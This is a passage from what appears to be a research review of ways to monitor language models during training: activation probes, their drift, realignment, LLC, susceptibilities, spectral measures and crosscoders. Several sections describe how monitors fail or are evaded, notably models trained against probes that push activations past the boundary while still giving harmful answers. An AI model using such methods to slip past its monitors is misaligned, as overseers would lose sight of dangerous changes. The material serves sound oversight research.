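Early work on whole pretraining runs used probes refitted at each checkpoint. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 360 pretraining checkpoints of an open 7-billion-parameter model released by the LLM360 project. They chose five concepts, which they called reliability, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness. For each concept, they fitted a new classifier to each of the 32 layers of every checkpoint. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated for the rest of the run. It was highest in the middle layers.

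This was encouraging for anyone hoping to fit a probe early, because that is possible only if the model already represents the concept. But training new classifiers at every checkpoint could not show whether a concept stayed in the same place. Qian and colleagues provided indirect evidence on this in another experiment. They took the difference-of-means direction for truthfulness from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of a chat model made from the finished model. The chat model's score for truthful and informative answers rose from 0.37 to 0.68, slightly above the 0.66 they obtained with a direction taken from the chat model itself. The old direction was therefore still related to truthfulness at the end of training. But steering a model is less demanding than monitoring it, because adding a roughly correct direction can work even if the probe's old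 threshold has become useless.

Refitted probes can also find information that a model does not use. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list of entities, each paired with a task, then some distracting text, and asked which task belonged to one of the entities. In one analysis of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with public checkpoints, the probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97% over pretraining, while the model's accuracy reached only 61%. Guessing among the listed tasks would give 17%. At the final checkpoint, the probe recovered the right answer on 95% of the questions the model got wrong. In another analysis, which used a middle layer chosen beforehand, the final probe accuracy was nearer 70%.

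They also looked for a delay between the probe's rise and the rise in correct answers, and found none distinguishable from zero. The probe was already above the guessing rate at the earliest checkpoint, so they could not tell from the data when the information first appeared.

### How quickly fixed probes fail

The fastest probe failure occurred in very small models. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained eight-layer networks from scratch on template-generated stories, which gave exact labels for names, places and objects. Probes that matched a network at one point in training fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further steps in all three runs tested. A correction fitted without any labels restored the probes' performance, which shows that the information was still in the network.

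Larger models that have finished their main training seem to drift less. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to two instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that the model should refuse. Duan tested them at six depths with five random seeds, for 2,520 combinations in all.

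The type of update made the largest difference. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, had little effect. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of 840 quantized cases, which offers some support for probing a compressed copy of a checkpoint to save money. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights, caused a drop of that size in 43% of cases, and LoRA fine-tuning on top of a quantized model did so in 54%. About one in seven fine-tuned cases ended with an AUROC below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe.

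The median loss under fine-tuning was only 0.04 to 0.06, so many probes held up well, but probes for some concepts were much more fragile than others. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-information cases lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the refusal cases. Fine-tuning that directly trained refusal left the refusal probe fairly stable, while fine-tuning on removing personal information did the most damage to the personal-information probe. A developer therefore cannot assume either that training on a subject will damage the probe for it or that it won't.

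AUROC can also understate how much worse a probe gets in practice. For harmful requests, the median drop in AUROC was only 0.024, but at a false alarm rate of 1%, the share of these requests that the probe caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Reinforcement learning caused drift as well. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model while it trained on coding rewards. The accuracy of a probe fixed at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while a refitted probe's accuracy fell only to 79.2%. Refitting avoided about half of the loss, so part of the fixed probe's failure came from a poor match with the later checkpoints. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that these figures do not cleanly separate movement from lost information. The figures also come from a single training branch, and the released package does not include the raw data behind them.

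### Repairing a probe

The obvious repair is to refit the probe, which recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in Duan's tests. Refitting is easy when the labels describe the inputs, such as whether a program is flawed, because the same labels apply at every checkpoint. It takes more work when the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether it was being deceptive, because someone has to collect and judge new examples from each checkpoint.

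Realignment needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new checkpoints to get pairs of activations, then fits a map that turns each new activation back into its old counterpart. The fixed probe reads the mapped activation. An affine map, Ah + c, multiplies the activation by a matrix A and adds a constant vector c, so it can undo a shift, a rotation or a stretch. Dingeto used about 7,000 pairs, and the map restored performance in all nine cases, including cases where the probe came from a separately trained network. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest required the map to stretch and mix the activations along 16 to 64 dimensions, so real drift is more complicated than the two-number example.

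Duan tried realignment on a smaller set of 216 cases, 111 of which had deteriorated enough to need it. All 111 met a lenient criterion for repair, which required a probe to regain half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. When Duan shuffled the pairs so that each combined activations from different texts, the repair failed, as expected.

Another approach is to describe activations in a way that depends less on a network's coordinates, for example by their similarity to the activations of reference texts, called anchors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Ordinary probes performed worse after the models were fine-tuned on refusals, and global anchors substantially reduced this decline. Local anchors helped with the smaller model but worsened the decline with the larger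 one.

Realignment can hide a dangerous change. Suppose a probe scores hostility, and fine-tuning makes the model somewhat more hostile on every input. All of the activations shift in the same direction, as in the table, and a map that sends them back to their old positions would subtract that shift. Removing a uniform shift is useful for a probe that tells flawed code from sound code, but if the probe tracks a disposition, the shift may be the change it is meant to detect. The developer should therefore record the average shift before realigning.

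No map can recover information that the network has lost. Dingeto trained the small language model Pythia-160M with an extra objective that kept 64 chosen words easy for a linear probe to read. Any increase in prediction error was too small to distinguish from zero. Newly fitted probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for an untreated model. When ordinary training continued without the extra objective, the AUROC fell below 0.85 within 250 steps and had almost returned to the untreated level by step 2,000. Outdated coordinates cannot explain this decline, because the probes were refitted. Applying the extra objective at every tenth step prevented most of the decline. A developer could use this method to keep a dangerous concept readable throughout a run, but would have to choose the concept beforehand and maintain the objective.

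### Training against the probe

A fixed probe performs even worse when it becomes part of the training objective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to lower their scores on probes for harmfulness or dishonesty. The harmfulness experiments included a version of Llama 3 8B with its tendency to refuse removed, and the dishonesty experiments used Qwen3-14B. The experiments compared fixed probes, probes fitted further after each change to the model, and probes fitted from scratch each time.

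With fixed probes, training moved the models' activations to the safe side of the boundary, which improved the scores, but the models' behaviour barely improved and they still produced harmful answers. With continuously updated probes, harmful answers became much less common, although the models rarely refused outright. One model, when asked how to make a bomb, explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Newly fitted probes distinguished harmful activations from harmless ones about as well after this training as before it.

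These experiments trained the model to lower the probe's score, so they don't show how fast a probe decays in an ordinary run. They do show that the shift in the two-number example can happen in a real model and conceal behaviour that has not changed. A developer who doesn't train against the probe directly, but keeps adjusting the training data until its alarms stop, applies a weaker form of the same pressure.

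### Probes that predict test scores

A developer can also train a probe to predict how well a checkpoint would do on a test. Liu, Lun and colleagues did this in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), using checkpoints of two open models, Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion). They had a checkpoint answer each of the probe's training questions several times, usually eight during pretraining, and recorded the share of correct answers. The probe learned to predict that share from the checkpoint's activations as the checkpoint read the question. The checkpoint then only has to read new questions, without answering them, which cut evaluation time from about an hour to three minutes.

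They compared a linear probe with two larger designs. One uses LoRA. The other, called a submodel probe, is a small transformer that runs alongside the main model and receives activations from successive layers. They also tried predicting success from the model's loss. The table gives each method's AUROC on one pretraining checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

| Test | Loss | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Submodel probe |
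|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

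On average, the linear probe did no better than the loss, and on mathematics it did no better than guessing. Whether a model will solve a problem seems to depend on more than the activation of a single layer along a single direction. The submodel probe's best result, on HumanEval, is based on only 64 test questions.

These figures measure how well a probe ranks questions within a single checkpoint. A developer watching a run also needs the average prediction to be right, and a probe can rank every question correctly even if its estimates are all too high or too low. It therefore matters a great deal whether a probe still works on later checkpoints. Liu and colleagues report that probes trained on earlier checkpoints remained useful on later ones, so a developer would not need to train a new probe for every checkpoint. Because simple probes can drift quickly, it would still be sensible to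 run the full test occasionally and compare its results with the probe's predictions.

These probes' labels come from tests, so the probes also miss any ability the tests fail to bring out. But they are faster than full evaluations, so a developer could use them to follow a known ability more closely between evaluations.

### Projections that nobody fitted

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, used probes that require no fitting. They drew 256 random directions, which they call "passive probes", and kept them fixed throughout training. At each checkpoint, they measured the activations along each direction and checked how closely these measurements tracked each example's difficulty for the finished network.

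Small vision networks were trained on three tasks, five times each. When the networks learned to estimate which way the surfaces in a photograph face, the average rank correlation between a random measurement and eventual difficulty rose from 0.13 to 0.19 over training. The association also strengthened when they learned to fill in missing parts of images, but stayed near its starting level when they learned to classify images. Fitted linear probes sometimes showed a different trend from the passive probes on the same networks.

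Nobody adjusts a passive probe, so any change in its readings must come from the network. If the activations rotate, each random direction in effect becomes another random direction, so the average over many of them should stay about the same. Rotation can reduce a fixed probe's accuracy, however, because that accuracy depends on one particular direction.

Passive probes give a faint signal. On the surface task, a single random direction accounted for about 6% of the variation in difficulty at the end of training, up from 3% at the start. Part of the rise may reflect the network's output. When Chandrasekhar and Melnyk removed the part of the activations that the output layer uses, a linear measure of the association no longer increased, though a nonlinear one did. Passive probes can reveal a change in how a network arranges its examples, but these experiments did not involve language models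 or anything dangerous.

### What the labels leave out

A fitted probe can find only the distinction in its labelled examples, which may be narrower than its name suggests. To probe for robustness, Qian and colleagues changed the case of 5% of the letters in some sentences and trained classifiers to tell those sentences from the originals. High accuracy shows that the model registers odd capital letters, but not that it copes well with disturbed input. Ravulapalli and Chadha had a similar problem with a task in which models must keep track of the contents of boxes. Their probe recovered the initial contents with 54% to 87% accuracy, but the contents after later changes with at most 29% accuracy, so the label "tracks the state of the world" would have been misleading.

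Even an accurate probe for flawed code would not detect a growing ability to manipulate people. The usual reply is that developers can run many probes at once, with little extra computation, to cover a family of related risks. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor, for example, tracks seven traits. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used sets of up to 16 probes on the same layer and treated an activation as harmful if any of them gave a positive score. Each harmful example had to trigger at least one probe, so different probes could specialise in different kinds of harm.

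This is a reasonable answer for risks the developer can list. A set can also react to a danger that nobody labelled, if it resembles one of the labelled kinds. But all 16 probes were trained on the same collection of harmful and harmless answers, and in those experiments the set performed much like a single linear probe. More probes also mean more false alarms, just as more frequent tests do. To keep the chance of any false alarm on a safe checkpoint at 5% with 16 independent probes, the developer would have to set each probe's false-alarm rate at about 0.3%, and would then miss more real dangers.

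Coverage can end sharply, as it did in Dingeto's experiment with Pythia-160M. For the 64 words that the extra training kept readable, a probe could tell true claims about the text from false ones with an AUROC of 0.99 when the false words were chosen at random. For the next 64 most common words, which the training left out, the AUROC was 0.66, no better than for the model without the extra training.

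## Measures that look for no particular structure

A fitted probe can detect only a danger that someone has already named. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed developmental interpretability, a way to study how a network develops without first choosing a concept to look for. Their working hypothesis was that much of what a network learns forms in phase transitions, which are changes between qualitatively different states, like the freezing of water. Physicists can detect freezing from a bulk quantity such as density, without following individual molecules. The researchers hoped that bulk measurements of a network would likewise show when new structure was forming, so that developers would know when to look more closely.

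The research organisation Timaeus launched in October 2023 to pursue this idea, without knowing how common such transitions were or whether anyone could detect them. Four months later it reported that learning did happen in distinct stages, but that these were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps, so it started calling them "developmental stages". A monitor that checks only for sudden jumps could miss a change spread over a large part of the run.

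### What the local learning coefficient measures

The main measure in this work is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. The theory treats a network's loss (its prediction error) as the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights. A point is degenerate if the weights can change in some directions without raising the loss.

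Suppose a network has one weight, w, and the lowest loss is at w = 0. If the loss is w², it stays below a small tolerance ε as long as w is within ε^(1/2) of zero. If the loss is w⁴, w can move as far as ε^(1/4). With ε = 0.0001, the acceptable range is 0.02 wide for w² and 0.2 wide for w⁴. The LLC, written λ, is the exponent that describes how fast this range shrinks as the tolerance tightens. It is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, and a lower value means a more degenerate landscape.

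With more weights, the range becomes a volume V(ε), which shrinks roughly as ε^λ, apart from a slower-changing logarithmic factor. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the acceptable region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, λ falls to 1/2. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weights that matter, where a weight that matters only weakly counts as less than one. Researchers also use it to measure the model's complexity. Ordinary measures of curvature miss some of these weak effects, because the second derivative of w⁴ is zero at its minimum, just as it is for a flat line.

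### Estimating it, and how the estimate goes wrong

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly, so researchers sample weights near the checkpoint and calculate

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*))

Here w* is the checkpoint's weights, L is the loss and n is the number of data points. Weights w are sampled with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), where β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss and γ controls how strongly it favours weights near the checkpoint. E[L(w)] is the average loss over these samples. When γ = 0, this average is 1/(2nβ) for L(w) = w² and 1/(4nβ) for L(w) = w⁴, so the formula gives exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

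The usual sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The researcher starts with a copy of the checkpoint and repeatedly makes the update

w ← w − (η/2)(nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)) + noise

where ∇L is the slope of the loss on a small batch of data, η is the step size and the noise has variance η. Each update moves the copy slightly downhill, pulls it back towards the checkpoint and adds a random nudge. In a degenerate landscape the copy can wander a long way before its loss rises much, which gives a low estimate.

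The settings can make the estimate wrong even in the simplest case. The table shows estimates for the loss w², for which the correct answer is 0.5, with nβ = 100 and a sampler that has run for a long time.

| Tether γ | Step size η | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.02 | grows without limit |
| 200 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |

A large step size doubles the estimate, and a strong tether makes w² look like w⁴. Stopping early would make the estimate too low, because with the settings in the first row, the sampler has reached only a third of its eventual spread after 20 updates.

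The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint from an unfinished run may not have reached. If the checkpoint is still on a slope, the sampler can move to a lower loss and produce a negative estimate, which is impossible for a true LLC. A stronger tether prevents this but also lowers the estimate, as the last row shows. Developers should therefore keep the settings the same throughout a run and pay more attention to the shape of the curve than to its values. Timaeus reported accurate estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, but these networks are much simpler than language models.

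### Why complexity might grow in stages

Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect stages, at least for a Bayesian learner. Such a learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately nL + λ ln n, where n is the number of examples, L is the loss and λ is the LLC, a measure of complexity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution scores 569 and the complex one 628, so the learner prefers the simple one. At about 9,100 examples it switches to the complex one, so the loss falls and the LLC rises.

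Developers don't train networks this way, and researchers don't yet know how far the theory applies to ordinary training. The example also explains only increases in the LLC, but experiments have found decreases too.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters in two layers of attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. It was trained on part of the Pile, a public text collection. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned regression. Each input listed pairs of x and y that followed a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and the model had to predict the next y.

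Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each LLC curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and marked a boundary wherever the slope came close to zero. This divided each run into five stages. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure that coincided with the stages.

| Model | Steps | Change found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
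| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common phrases and starts using word position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model makes better use of earlier text |
| Language | after 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
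| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs as many normalisation weights go to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The collapse of these weights spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression | after 320,000 | No significant change found |

An induction head helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text, the head helps the model predict "B" after a later "A".

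The researchers used a different test for each kind of change. For the first language stage, they compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies of token pairs, and found the closest match near the first boundary. To check when word position became useful, they removed position information and measured how much the loss increased. For the fourth stage, they measured how much the model's predictions improved when it was given more of the text.

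The best argument for monitoring the LLC comes from the regression model. In its third and fourth stages, the model kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on large ones, and its LLC fell sharply. A developer who watched only the average loss would have seen steady improvement. In the same model, measures based on second derivatives did not show the clear boundaries that the LLC did.

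The matching is weaker evidence that the LLC would work as an alarm. Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then looked for events to explain them, using several measures from earlier research on induction heads. Other random seeds produced similar stages, so the boundaries are unlikely to be accidents of one run, but two of the ten stages had no explanation. A developer watching a live run would also have to recognise a plateau without seeing the rest of the curve. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as gaining the ability to learn from context, to produce visible plateaus.

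One result suggested that structure was forming ahead of behaviour. The heads that later made up the induction circuit began to exchange information during the second stage, before the outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. But Hoogland and colleagues found this with a measure designed for pairs of heads, and they already knew which heads would matter.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, calls the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective". Researchers have detected transitions after training and matched them to events they already knew about. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. The review makes the same criticism of nearly all claims that internal changes can give early warning.

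### Using susceptibilities to interpret an alarm

When the LLC curve bends, the developer still has to find out what changed. One approach is to estimate the LLC for a single attention head or on a single type of text. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on a two-layer transformer in which heads with the same function developed similar LLC curves. These estimates take a lot of computation, and researchers have demonstrated them only on toy models.

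Susceptibilities offer more detail. They measure how each component of a network would respond if a particular token, in its context, became slightly more common in the data. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, define the susceptibility of a component C as

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Here ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, L is the average loss and φ_C is a quantity calculated for the component. The covariance measures how its two arguments vary together across weights sampled near the checkpoint, as they are for the LLC.

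Suppose the sampler visits four sets of weights, and the token's loss differs from the average by 0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. If the quantity for one head is 1, 1, 3 and 3, the covariance is −0.2 and the susceptibility is 0.2, so the head responds to the token. If the quantity for another head is 1, 3, 1 and 3, its susceptibility is zero, which means it does not respond. The susceptibilities of all the heads form a response profile for that token.

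According to the theory behind the method, two tokens have similar profiles if they follow their contexts for similar reasons. Gordon and colleagues tested this on Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model. They calculated profiles for 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text and sorted the tokens into 510 interpretable clusters. One cluster contained the exponent 2 in algebraic expressions, and another contained the comma in lists of email addresses. Decimal points and sentence-ending full stops fell into different clusters. About half of the clusters matched features found in a larger Pythia model by a sparse autoencoder, a separate tool that splits activations into more interpretable parts. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

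Earlier work tracked susceptibilities through the training of a 3-million-parameter transformer. Responses to particular patterns were small at first and then grew quickly. A developer could therefore compare susceptibility profiles before and after a bend in the LLC curve. In the imagined run, stronger responses only on French text would suggest better grammar, while stronger responses to flawed programs would be a reason to run the hacking evaluation.

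The clusters give some information about what the model is learning, which an alarm alone does not, but less than a probe or an evaluation would. They mostly describe patterns of grammar, formatting and notation, not abilities such as planning an attack. Someone also has to interpret them, and the sampled text has to include examples of whatever the model is learning.

### Counting the directions in use

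Spectral measures are simpler because they don't require sampling weights. The developer runs a set of texts through a checkpoint and collects the activations in a matrix, with one row for each text or token and one column for each unit. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how strongly the activations extend in different directions.

RankMe turns these values into an effective number of directions. The developer divides each singular value by their sum to get its share, pᵢ, and calculates

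RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If two directions have equal shares, RankMe is 2. If their shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the sum in the brackets is about 0.33 and RankMe is only about 1.4, because the activations lie mostly along the first direction. A later section compares RankMe and held-out loss as ways to monitor a training run.

The participation ratio, another count of this kind, is the square of the sum of the variances in each direction, divided by the sum of their squares. If the activations are centred on zero, the variances are proportional to the squared singular values, so two singular values with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give a participation ratio of only 1.02. Two reasonable measures can therefore disagree about whether a second direction matters.

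Rotating the activations can ruin a fixed probe but leaves both measures unchanged. In the earlier example of four programs, the participation ratio is 2 at the early checkpoint, after the shift and after the rotation. It would also stay at 2 if the activations for flawed and sound programs changed places, so it would not reveal that change.

### An abrupt change early in Pythia-1.4B

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, ran 96 long documents through each model and recorded two numbers for each document at every layer they studied. The first was the participation ratio of the document's token activations, and the second was how far the document's average activation lay from that of the other documents, relative to the spread within the document. In eight finished models, the later layers all settled in the same small region of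 a graph of these two numbers, while in most of 156 untrained networks they drifted away from it.

Song and colleagues then examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of later-layer readings inside the region jumped from almost zero to a large majority. In the same interval, the share of a document's movement across the graph that carries over from one layer to the next dropped abruptly to near zero, and it changed much less afterwards. This share is about 29% in untrained networks and close to zero in trained ones.

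This is a clear transition in a model far larger than those in the LLC experiments, but it came in the first 0.4% of a 143,000-step run. The network began to process documents like a trained model at that point, long before any dangerous ability would be likely to appear. The measurements also cannot show whether the change took five steps or 250. A single reading could mislead a developer, because the later layers of the untrained network also happened to lie inside the region.

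### Curvature before grokking

The strongest claims of early warning come from experiments on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Its training accuracy is perfect for thousands of steps while its test accuracy stays poor, and then its test accuracy rises quickly. Because the gap is long, researchers can check whether an internal signal appears during it.

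Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used a measure called the commutator defect. Starting from a checkpoint, the researcher takes one training step on a batch of data A and then one on batch B, then returns to the checkpoint and takes the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the lengths of the two steps that start from the checkpoint. If the loss landscape is a uniform slope, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero.

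For example, suppose the loss is w²/2 on batch A and (w − 2)²/2 on batch B, and the checkpoint is at w = 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on A first gives w = 3.44 and training on B first gives w = 3.42, a difference of 0.02. The initial steps are 0.4 and 0.2 long, so the defect is 0.02/(0.4 × 0.2), or 0.25.

Xu trained small transformers on two tasks. In SCAN, the model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other task, it outputs how deeply a string of brackets is nested. The models had about 1.5 million and 150,000 parameters. The alarm went off when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. Xu counted grokking as complete when test accuracy was at least 98% in three consecutive tests.

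On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of them, and there was no alarm in the other. On the bracket task, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and Xu's table gives an alarm before grokking for each of the 15. The table below shows five of the runs.

| Task | Learning rate | Alarm at step | Grokking at step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 | 112,000 |
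| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 | 14,500 |
| SCAN | 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Brackets | 0.00003 | 3,000 | 68,000 | 65,000 |
| Brackets | 0.003 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 |

Slower runs generally had longer lead times. Xu fitted a curve in which lead time is proportional to the grokking step raised to a power, which was 1.18 for SCAN, 1.13 for brackets and 1.27 in earlier work on arithmetic. Because these powers are above 1, the predicted lead time grows faster than the grokking step and eventually exceeds it, which is impossible. The SCAN formula reaches this point at about 39,000 steps. For the run that grokked at step 115,000, it places the alarm about 25,000 steps before training began.

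The formula also requires the grokking step, which a developer does not yet know when the alarm occurs. In the second and third rows of the table, two runs had the same learning rate and alarm step, but one grokked 12,000 steps later than the other. The alarm suggested that a change was coming, but a developer could not have used it to predict when.

Lead time also depends heavily on the definition of grokking. In a separate analysis, Xu dated grokking to the first step at which test accuracy reached 95%. For the three bracket runs with a learning rate of 0.001, this reduced the average lead time from about 4,700 steps to 800. Much of the apparent warning therefore came after the models had learned most of the task.

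It is less clear how often the defect would cause false alarms. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs, but the evidence given is that none of the runs grokked, which doesn't show that none set off the alarm. In the earlier arithmetic experiments, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that never grokked, well above the tenfold threshold. The defect can also rise without a change in curvature. In the example above, moving the checkpoint from w = 4 to w = 2.5 raises it from 0.25 to 1.6 only because the steps become shorter. A network that has memorised its training data also takes short steps, so its defect could rise for the same reason.

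Xu's interventions suggest that the defect is more than a by-product of memorisation. Disturbances intended to increase the defect made grokking about 32% faster on SCAN and 50% faster on brackets, although a stronger disturbance prevented grokking on SCAN. Suppressing the related part of the training updates delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, including arithmetic. A spectral measure of the weights' path through training was less consistent, as it began to fall before grokking on brackets but kept rising during grokking on SCAN.

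None of this has been shown to apply to large language models. Xu tested only models with 1.5 million parameters or fewer, and Barez and colleagues note that no study has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking transfer to large-scale pretraining.

### What a developer still has to choose

These measures are agnostic about concepts, but each depends on other choices.

| Measure | Data | Other choices |
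|---|---|---|
| LLC | Text used to calculate the loss | Tether, step size, sampling time, rule for finding plateaus |
| Susceptibilities | Tokens and their contexts | Components to measure, sampling settings, clustering method |
| RankMe and participation ratio | Texts to run through the model | Layer, tokens, centring |
| Commutator defect | Batches from the training set | Step size, alarm threshold |

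The choice of data can hide a danger. Suppose one weight matters only for text about hacking, which makes up one part in 10,000 of the evaluation data. Its effect on the average loss is 0.0001w², compared with w² for an ordinary weight. With nβ = 100 and a light tether of γ = 2, the ordinary weight adds 0.495 to the estimated LLC, but the hacking weight adds only 0.005. The developer could restore the hacking weight's full contribution by estimating the LLC on hacking text alone, but would have to know in advance that hacking was the danger.

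## Comparing consecutive checkpoints with crosscoders

A developer can see from a bend in the LLC curve that two checkpoints differ, but not how. To find out, the developer can use model diffing, which compares the internal workings of two versions of a model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to software tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed, so that they don't have to reread the whole program.

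The main tool for comparing consecutive checkpoints is the crosscoder, which lists features that have appeared, strengthened or faded between them. Researchers don't have to choose the concepts beforehand, as they do with a probe. They can also interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, which isn't possible with the local learning coefficient (LLC).

### Why separate dictionaries are hard to match

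A layer of a neural network seems to represent more concepts than it has units. It can do this by giving each concept its own direction in the activations and using only a few of these directions at a time. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions. It learns a dictionary of thousands of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. One feature might be active on legal language and another on closing brackets.

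Two checkpoints are hard to compare by the obvious method, which is to train a dictionary on each and look for features that only one has. The numbering is arbitrary, so feature 512 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 512 in the other. Matching features by direction is unreliable because training can rotate the activations. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Learning to Read Out* that dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn partly different features. A feature with no match may therefore reflect a change in the model or just an accident of fitting.

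Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched features by the texts that activate them. They recorded each feature's activity on 20,000 tokens, paired the features of neighbouring checkpoints one to one, and kept pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. Features appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards.

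About 50 features in each model stayed stable through most of the run. Removing all 51 from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90, while removing a similar number of narrow features made no measurable difference. In the larger model the gap was smaller, with increases of 0.52 and 0.24. The counts of new and lost features depend on the correlation cut-off, because a pair with a correlation of 0.49 counts as one feature disappearing and another appearing.

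### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single dictionary from all the checkpoints together. The developer runs the same texts through every checkpoint and collects the activations at one layer. For a given token, let a_c be the activation at checkpoint c. The encoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths, f:

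f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c a_c + b)

E_c is a matrix for checkpoint c, b is a vector of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared list:

â_c = Σ_i f_i d_c,i + b_c

Here d_c,i is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c, and b_c is another vector of constants. Feature 512 now has the same number at every checkpoint and responds to the same texts, but its direction and length can change. The developer fits the crosscoder by minimising

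loss = Σ_c |a_c − â_c|² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i |d_c,i|

The squared differences measure the reconstruction error. The term multiplied by λ is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the crosscoder from using many features at once. It includes the length |d_c,i| because the crosscoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction.

If an early checkpoint does not represent a feature, giving the feature any length there increases both the error and the penalty. Fitting therefore pushes that length towards zero, so a feature's length at each checkpoint measures how strongly that checkpoint represents it.

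### New, shared and lost features

The relative decoder norm compares a feature's length at two checkpoints:

R = |d_2,i| / (|d_1,i| + |d_2,i|)

The table shows how this might look for checkpoints 60 and 80 of the imagined run.

| Texts that activate the feature | Length at 60 | Length at 80 | R | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does not check the size of its input | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | New |
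| Closing brackets | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Stronger |
| French articles | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Shared |
| Fragments of web addresses | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Lost |

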